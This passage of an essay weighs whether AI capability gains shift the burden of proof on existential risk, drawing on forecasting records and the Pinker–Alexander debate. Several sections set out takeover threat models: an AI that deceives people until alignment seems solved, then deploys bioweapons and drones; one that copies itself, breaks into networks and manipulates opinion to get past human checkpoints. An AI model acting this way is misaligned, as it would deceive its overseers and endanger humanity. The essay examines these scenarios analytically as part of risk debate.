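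His main example is the *Challenger* disaster. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail catastrophically. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Boisjoly later told the commission investigating the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally those who wanted to launch had to prove it safe.

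NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, that the risk was about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. It flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

Price looks for a stricter safety standard than the Shuttle's for AI that might kill everyone, and suggests commercial aviation's. Airlines operate around 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from such AI.

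A doubter would find it very hard to get below this figure. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger is almost certainly talking nonsense, but allows a one in a million chance that his 10 per cent is correct. That alone makes the risk 1 in 10 million. Price accepts that the case for setting existential risk aside therefore has to meet an exceedingly high bar, and he asks whether dismissive experts have realistically considered that they might be wrong.

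The aviation figure is much more reasonable as a test of whether a risk deserves any attention than as a limit on the risk people should accept, because paying attention takes little effort. An accident that kills 200 people is about 40 million times smaller than one that kills 8 billion. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion, it would be about 1 in 400 trillion. Nobody could keep to that limit, since the risk of extinction from an asteroid is almost certainly higher.

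Price considers the objection that the Shuttle engineers had objective probabilities and nobody has them for AI. He replies that this is a difference of degree. There had been no large statistical trials of the Shuttle either, and people often have to act on rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but the difference is large. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about and had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence or been able to examine one.

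### Pascal's mugging

The NASA manager's question has a more general form. If a big enough disaster justifies caution at any probability, someone could block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however low a probability he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

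Price replies first that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the concern, so they listen to the engineer who designed the seal and not to a stranger in the street. Price's second reply is that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This was already true in 2023, and claims since then have been, if anything, more alarming. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

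The second reply depends on the first, because a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a low one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 per cent sounds scientific and gains authority from his job, though no data support it. If that is right, the figure is poor evidence of the true probability. But Shendruk would need to show much more to make the case a mugging. The true probability might be 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, and those are still ordinary probabilities, like those of events people insure against.

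The expected loss also depends on whether future people count. If only people now alive count, at most about 8 billion lives are at stake, and a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life. That is too small for a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates the decision. If 10 quadrillion possible future people also count, the same chance has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which is large enough to raise the problem again. Arguments from high stakes are therefore stronger when they work for the present population alone.

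In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He calculates that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't rely on astronomical numbers of future people or on a probability too small to imagine. Its weak point is whether mathematicians could achieve a reduction of that size, since Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty would probably do far more.

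### What caution could cost

Andreessen answers the stakes argument quite differently, by arguing that caution also causes deaths. In his later manifesto, quoted by Fortune (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could have prevented some of the deaths that occur during the delay.

This is a serious consideration, and it can be weighed against Gowers's figure. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year delay would then result in 6 million more deaths, and it would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. On this count at least, someone should favour the delay only if they think a year of extra safety research would reduce the risk by more than that. Andreessen's point therefore complicates the stakes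 argument but doesn't defeat it.

The comparison gets harder if delay also carries catastrophic risks. A slowdown by careful companies might let a reckless one take the lead, or leave humanity without AI that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. These scenarios are speculative, but so is AI takeover, and a bar low enough to admit one kind will admit the other. Under "Big bang, low bar", people should then take both dangers seriously, but the rule doesn't determine which policy to choose. To choose, they need to estimate which danger is more probable and how much each policy would change it, and the rule was supposed to work without precise estimates.

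The stakes argument is strongest when it supports precautions that involve little or no delay. Alignment research, tests of new models and emergency planning all have small downsides compared with stopping development, and they mostly don't make a rival's victory or a pandemic more likely.

### Belief and precaution

The rule about extraordinary evidence is about how confident to be, while Price's rule is about when a danger is improbable enough to ignore. Both can hold, because people can sensibly prepare for a danger they don't expect, as a family does when it buys a smoke alarm.

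*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* asks people who confidently dismiss the risk whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. Those who call it negligible are making a strong empirical claim, so the demand for extraordinary evidence now applies to them. Being sure to within 1 in 10 million about a technology nobody has built would be extraordinary too. Those who think people should ignore the risk anyway may be thinking of the downsides of caution, in which case they should say what those are.

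Williams accepts both rules. He demands extraordinary evidence for claims of rapid superintelligence and is sceptical of them. But he says none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Gowers is even less committed. He used to worry more about climate change, and when he joined Tsimerman's panel he didn't know how worried about AI he should be.

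Two burdens of proof already existed before the recent progress. Anyone who wanted others to believe that AI would probably destroy humanity had to show it, and was far from doing so. As of 2023, nobody who wanted society to disregard the possibility had met their own burden of showing that it was negligible.

That second burden does not depend on capability gains. It rests on an enormous possible loss and a probability that nobody can confidently call tiny. It would exist even if AI progress had stopped at GPT-4, as long as progress might one day have resumed. Readers who took Turing seriously in 1951 could have made the same argument, although they could have done very little about the risk.

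## The argument from capability gains, premise by premise

High stakes alone can't show that AI progress has shifted the burden of proof, since the stakes were just as high before the progress happened. Showing that takes a separate argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Many people doubted existential risk because they thought there were limits to what AI could do.
2. AI has since passed many of those limits.
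3. Nobody has a good reason to think that the next limit lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.
4. So people who still doubt the risk must now give a positive reason for their doubt.

The argument leaves out what a powerful AI would try to do and whether people could stop it. It may still work against people whose only doubt was about capability.

### What AI could do by November 2026

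The evidence for premise 2 is strong, at least for tasks whose results a computer can check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Williams notes that on certain software tasks, the longest time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months is slightly more than threefold growth per year, and doubling every four months is eightfold.

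In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how quickly this growth overtook her forecast. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

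The gains are easier to see in mathematics. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, pointed out that they could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). They expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof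 Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution, as it had for the Navier–Stokes problem, which an internal OpenAI model solved earlier in the year.

Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore better evidence of what AI can contribute to research than of what it can do alone. It is still a large advance over miscounting trophies. The research group Epoch AI, known for FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, now also runs a version made up of unsolved problems.

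Epoch has also tested whether AI could do its own employees' jobs, with much less impressive results. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, none of the six met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

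Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how well models do real work, which could explain how a model might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at an ordinary job. Benchmark designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. METR's November update supports this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

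Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a projected horizon of 33 hours therefore achieved 80 per cent success at OpenAI only on tasks of about an hour. Some of the gap may arise because real work is messy and the instructions are often incomplete, but an AI trying to take over the world would have to cope with messiness too.

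These results limit premise 2 without refuting it. AI has passed many of the limits that sceptics named, but it remains weaker where success is hard to check. This weakness affects only some dangerous abilities. A computer can check whether a software flaw is real, and AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026. Outwitting governments over several years is more like designing a useful test, because it requires judgement and the feedback comes late.

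### What Steven Pinker predicted

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is a good test case for premise 1, because he has written about the limits of AI for years and one of his critics, Scott Alexander, has kept track. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030. He has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

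In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He maintained that most existential risk scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which went through Pinker's old predictions. Pinker answered at much greater length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

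The most revealing of the old predictions comes from a 2022 exchange between Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Asked whether each larger GPT model would avoid the silly mistakes of the one before, Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought the models were crippled by having no model of the world, and that enormous amounts of training text could at best compensate for this. In 2023 he pointed out that AI still could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Larger models did stop making these mistakes. After several such failed predictions, Alexander has good reason to discount Pinker's doubts about the next model.

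Pinker had other reasons for doubt besides the predictions. In the same 2022 essay, he wrote that even if larger models avoided the mistakes, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, a concept he considered meaningless. He also admitted that deep learning had already refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. In *Enlightenment Now*, published before GPT-3 existed, his answer to the danger of an all-powerful and malevolent computer was that people should not build one, which is advice that doesn't depend on what language models can do.

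Premise 1 is true of part of Pinker's scepticism. It fits Melanie Mitchell's 2023 case better, because she argued mainly from what language models could not learn. It hardly fits Franzen, who expects very capable AI and trusts it to value humanity. The word "many" in the premise is probably justified, but a conclusion about "people who still doubt the risk" needs a premise closer to "all".

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

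Pinker's main objection to premise 3 is that it treats intelligence as a single substance that a machine could accumulate until it became dangerous. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concludes that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that people will build better and better gadgets rather than a superintelligence.

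Alexander thinks his argument needs only the ordinary, non-philosophical sense of intelligence. In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He adds that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, birds and primates. Among AI models from different generations, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

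Pinker had answered the point about *g* in 2022 by comparing *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but does not explain how a car moves. The comparison supports both sides. Someone who knows nothing about engines can predict that a car with far more horsepower than another will win a race, but no amount of horsepower will make a car float.

Current models also provide some evidence for each side. They have improved at many things at once, as Alexander says, but their strengths still differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's model set a record on Epoch's mathematics index while remaining behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's next model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks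 that people do on a computer. He still found it well behind people in important areas. Robbins (2026) asks "Smarter at what?" of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice.

That is a fair question, but premise 3 could still be true. An AI could be dangerous if it were much better than people at breaking into computers, making money and persuading people, even if it wrote poor research proposals. Pinker is right that nobody should infer these abilities from a score on a mathematics test, so they should be tested separately.

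### Whether there is a ceiling

A series can rise forever without passing a given level. For example, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this to happen just below human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, gives reasons to expect that progress won't level off there.

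MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Human brains also evolved under constraints that machines don't have. For example, a wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright, whereas developers can add computing power to an AI by connecting more chips.

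These are good reasons to think that human intelligence is not a natural maximum, but they are weaker evidence that current methods will surpass it in every field. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and use the rules of Go to determine the winner of each one immediately. Nobody can run a million practice wars or elections in three days and learn from the results. The METR and Epoch tests suggest that such fast, clear feedback still matters.

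Premise 3 is that nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling below dangerous capability. This rules out confidence that AI will stop improving before it becomes dangerous, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is above that level. Someone who is completely ignorant of where the ceiling lies should spread their probability over many levels, including some just above current models.

The most direct evidence about a ceiling comes from a METR study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was helping to do the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic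 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust, but the study counts against the idea that progress had already begun to stall.

### Whether knowledge needs experiment

Pinker also has a better reason to expect limits. However clever a machine is, it has to learn about the world by observing it and running experiments, which takes time.

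He developed this in 2022 in reply to a thought experiment by Aaronson, who imagined an AI that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. With thousands of such minds, including copies of other geniuses, people would have little intellectual work left to lead. Aaronson wanted to show that something would clearly deserve the name "superintelligence", and that whether anyone could build it is therefore a question for engineers.

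Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius in many areas, including world affairs, where he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. An AI that gave the same advice in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in searching all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra assumption doubled the number of theories, for example, a thousandfold increase in speed would extend the search by only about ten assumptions. Aaronson answered that he had imagined speeding up an AI that already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. He seems right, since Einstein did not find relativity by trying every theory in turn.

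The need for experiments is harder to avoid. Pinker wrote that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would still produce data "at a rate set by the world". Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. Making the thinking a thousand times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over eight. AI might save more time by designing better trials, but it could not quickly find out what a drug does to people over five years.

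This fits the pattern of recent progress, which has been fastest in mathematics and software, where a computer can provide the feedback. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect AI to transform medicine or manufacturing more slowly than it transformed mathematics. How much it reduces the danger depends on how much new knowledge an AI would need to cause harm. Designing an unprecedented weapon would probably require laboratory work. Breaking into a bank, impersonating a minister or paying people to do things mainly requires existing knowledge, and an AI could try another target if an attempt failed. The need for experiments therefore makes some routes to catastrophe slower and easier to notice but barely affects others.

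### From capability to risk

If someone accepts the first three premises and becomes much more confident that powerful AI is coming, how much more worried should they be?

The same evidence can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, to powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at most cognitive work. They think the progress since then had a 72 per cent chance of happening if powerful AI was on its way, and a 2 per cent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 72/2, or 36. Multiplying the odds by 36 gives 36 to 4, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9.

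Another premise is that a powerful AI would be misaligned. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about equally likely whether this premise is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the proof barely changes the probability of misalignment.

The overall risk from misaligned AI is the product of three probabilities:

Risk = P(powerful AI) × P(misaligned, if powerful) × P(catastrophe, if both).

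Someone sceptical of the danger might give the last two premises a probability of 0.1 each, while someone concerned about it might give them 0.5 each. All the numbers are only illustrative.

| | Powerful AI | Misaligned, if powerful | Catastrophe, if both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sceptic, before the gains | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Danger sceptic, after the gains | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
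| Concerned person, before the gains | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Concerned person, after the gains | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

Both estimates have risen 4.5-fold, but the concerned person's is still 25 times the sceptic's. Further progress would not change that ratio, because they disagree only about the other two probabilities. If powerful AI became certain, their estimates would be 1 per cent and 25 per cent.

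The rise could greatly change what the danger sceptic should do. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the possible loss and halves the risk is worth taking once the risk exceeds 0.2 per cent. The sceptic's estimate was exactly at that threshold before the gains and is well above it afterwards. They might reasonably support more precautions while still thinking a catastrophe is very unlikely.

People who had expected the gains should change their minds much less. Someone who already gave powerful AI a probability of 0.9 in 2022 could raise it only to 1, so their estimate of the risk could rise by at most a ninth. Treating the new 0.9 as the risk itself would repeat von Wendt's mistake about Bengio's figure, and would mean setting both other probabilities to 1.

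This limits what premise 4 can establish. Capability sceptics who relied on a limit that AI has passed need a new reason, or they will lose the argument as it stands. This tactical burden has shifted to them because the evidence has changed. Danger sceptics have to defend their low estimates of misalignment and catastrophe, but they had to do that before the gains too.

### Whether the other probabilities stay fixed

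The table keeps the chances of misalignment and catastrophe constant while AI gets more capable, which is convenient but probably wrong.

There are reasons to think both should rise. A more capable AI's work is harder for people to check, and the AI may be better at hiding what they would object to. It would also be harder to stop if it turned against them. If AI speeds up its own development, as METR's study suggests it has begun to do, researchers will have less time to find problems before the next model arrives.

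There are also reasons to think they should fall. A more capable model may better understand what its developers want, although it would still have to act on that understanding. Amodei argued for a slowdown partly on the grounds that researchers can now study models with the relevant abilities. AI could help with alignment research, and trustworthy systems could help defend people against dangerous ones. People might also take more care with a technology that frightens them.

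Modest changes in these probabilities can matter as much as the whole rise in capability. If the danger sceptic doubled both from 0.1 to 0.2, their estimate after the gains would be 3.6 per cent instead of 0.9. If they halved both to 0.05, it would be 0.225 per cent, almost exactly what it was before the gains. Someone could therefore accept everything Alexander says about GPT models and end up no more worried than before. But pointing to AI's weaknesses would no longer be enough. They would need grounds for thinking that AI is becoming easier to align or control, and those would have to come mostly from evidence about how AI systems behave rather than how much they can do.

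### Why superintelligence might not mean extinction

Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, concentrates on the last of the three probabilities. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon. He also denies that they are superintelligent yet, though he thinks they presumably will be eventually. He objects that even if one grants the intelligence and the motive, someone still has to explain how machines would kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. In his view, people who predict extinction imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how wars work.

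The objection is good because killing everyone is extremely hard. People live on remote islands, in deserts and on submarines, and they adapt when attacked. A pathogen that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive.

*AI 2027* is one attempt to supply the missing story. In the passage that opens Pinker's November essay, an AI quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. The story is specific enough to account for people in bunkers and submarines, but each detail is another thing that has to go right for the AI, so the story is less probable than the general claim it illustrates.

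A common reply is that nobody needs to know the AI's moves in advance, just as a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to say how. The beginner can be sure because both sides start with the same pieces and only skill matters. A grandmaster who started with only a king and a few pawns might well lose. People would start with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, and an AI would have to win control of enough of them before its intelligence could decide the outcome, so Marcus is right to want an account of how it would do that.

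His objection is also much stronger against extinction than against existential risk in the wider sense. Those 80 million survivors might never recover control of the world, and an AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing most people. Marcus gives a good reason to lower the probability that a hostile superintelligence would cause extinction, but he would need to say more to show that humanity would stay in control.

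### Whether people would stop it in time

Another reason to keep the last probability low is that people would have several chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could decide to stop at each of these checkpoints.

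Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer relies on the first of these checkpoints. The researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would want to preserve them until machines could run the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice that an AI was killing them and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.)

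Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on checkpoints once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on the financial markets, manipulate public opinion and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is plausible about computers, but they pay rather little attention to the physical world. Breaking into networks would not be enough to build a chip factory, and an AI would remain vulnerable for as long as it depended on human workers.

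But the AI might spend those years being helpful. In *AI 2027*, it waits until people believe they have solved alignment, and it cures most diseases and ends poverty. People would then pass one checkpoint after another without seeing any reason to stop. Richards and colleagues may be right that an AI would preserve humanity as long as it needed people, but that is little evidence of what it would do afterwards.

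Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the decision about whether to build a superintelligence at all. Preventing it at that stage would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everybody able to build it to refrain. Abilities sometimes appear in new models unexpectedly, and companies under competitive pressure have a reason to play down the danger. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI developers to pause for six months, none of them did. Since September 2026 the heads of several leading companies have called for a slower pace, which makes cooperation look somewhat less hopeless, although slowing down is much harder than calling for it.

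The checkpoints probably offer less protection than their number suggests, because whatever defeats one is likely to defeat others. If competition stops people from refusing to build a superintelligence, it will probably also stop them from refusing to let it run their factories. An AI that can deceive its developers about its aims may be able to deceive a government too. If there were five checkpoints, each with an independent, even chance of stopping the AI, it would get past all five about 3 per cent of the time. In the extreme case where whatever defeats one checkpoint defeats them all, it would get past all five half the time.

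The checkpoints argument gives danger sceptics the kind of positive reason for optimism that premise 4 requires. But it is partly a prediction that people will be alarmed enough to act, so a sceptic who relies on it needs other people to take the danger more seriously than the sceptic does.

### Speed, scale and direction

Williams offers a way to accept much of the argument from capability gains and remain a sceptic. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into claims about where AI is heading and claims about how fast and how far it will go. He has a lot of sympathy with sceptics about speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly than people at the leading companies expect, and superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, with more gradual effects on the world. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction.

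Pinker's arguments fit this description fairly well. The need for experiments is a reason to expect slower change, and his view of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms is a reason to expect uneven abilities. Neither these arguments nor the evidence from Epoch and METR gives a reason to think that AI will stop getting better at the work people now do. A model that averages 65 per cent on an employee's tasks cannot replace the employee, but such a score would have been astonishing in 2022.

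However, Williams is describing a trend in capability, and someone can accept that AI is becoming more capable without accepting that it is becoming more dangerous. LeCun would say that jet engines became more powerful and safer at the same time. If he is right about AI, faster progress might be good news.

Slower progress would reduce the danger as well as delay it. If superintelligence arrived in 2060 instead of 2030, researchers would have thirty more years to work on alignment, and people would keep control of factories and power stations for longer. But the danger would be smaller only if somebody used the extra years to prepare, so even a sceptic who expects slow progress has a reason to want that work to start.

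## What forecasting records and expert surveys show

Scott Alexander discounts Steven Pinker's doubts about the next AI model because Pinker was wrong about earlier ones. Some people go further and argue that anyone who underestimated AI progress has also lost credibility about extinction. Pinker made his predictions in words, but many other people gave probabilities and dates, including some who think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Their records show how wrong they were and whether those who expected faster progress were also more worried.

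### The superforecasters' record

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about world events that closed within two years. Organisers often grade forecasters with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

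In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted dangers to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so that forecast has a Brier score of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

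A single bad score proves little, because if someone gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, two or three of them should happen. But the superforecasters were not just unlucky. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that they expected the medal in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. It came after about three years, whereas the superforecasters had expected it to take 13 and the experts eight.

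The median AI expert also gave a higher chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, at 3 per cent compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. If the argument against the sceptics is right, we would expect the group that came closer on the medal to give the higher estimate of risk, as it did here. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two groups, and they differed in many other ways. For example, people who expect AI to matter a great deal are more likely to become AI experts. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI and still disagreed about extinction.

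### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions on many more questions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts were among those scored. In 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most people guessed. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and it could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies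 had passed that by July.

Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, but it happened in September 2026. Eric Schmidt had predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

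The many misses in the same direction are not independent, so they are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who guessed wrong about that would have underestimated progress on most of the questions. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. Company leaders may have done well partly because they knew what their own laboratories were about to release, which is little evidence of good judgement on other subjects.

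### Forecasters who expected too much

Some of the most worried people made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, the extinction scenario that Alexander co-wrote, appeared in April 2025 and contained many checkable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote it with him, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. For example, they had predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on a well-known test of fixing software problems by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, had grown slightly faster than they predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they had revised the overall figure to about 75 per cent.

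*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. His estimate is one of the highest, and his scenario was too fast, though it was far less wrong than the superforecasters were about the Olympiad. Todd also points out that the scenario showed the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later.

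Those dates have moved a good deal. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. On 10 November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026) reported the change under a headline about superintelligence arriving as soon as next year. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but revisions this large show how uncertain the earlier dates were. The new dates are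 at least close enough that everyone will soon be able to check them.

### Twenty-two people who did not persuade each other

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not understood the case for concern. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of this second group.

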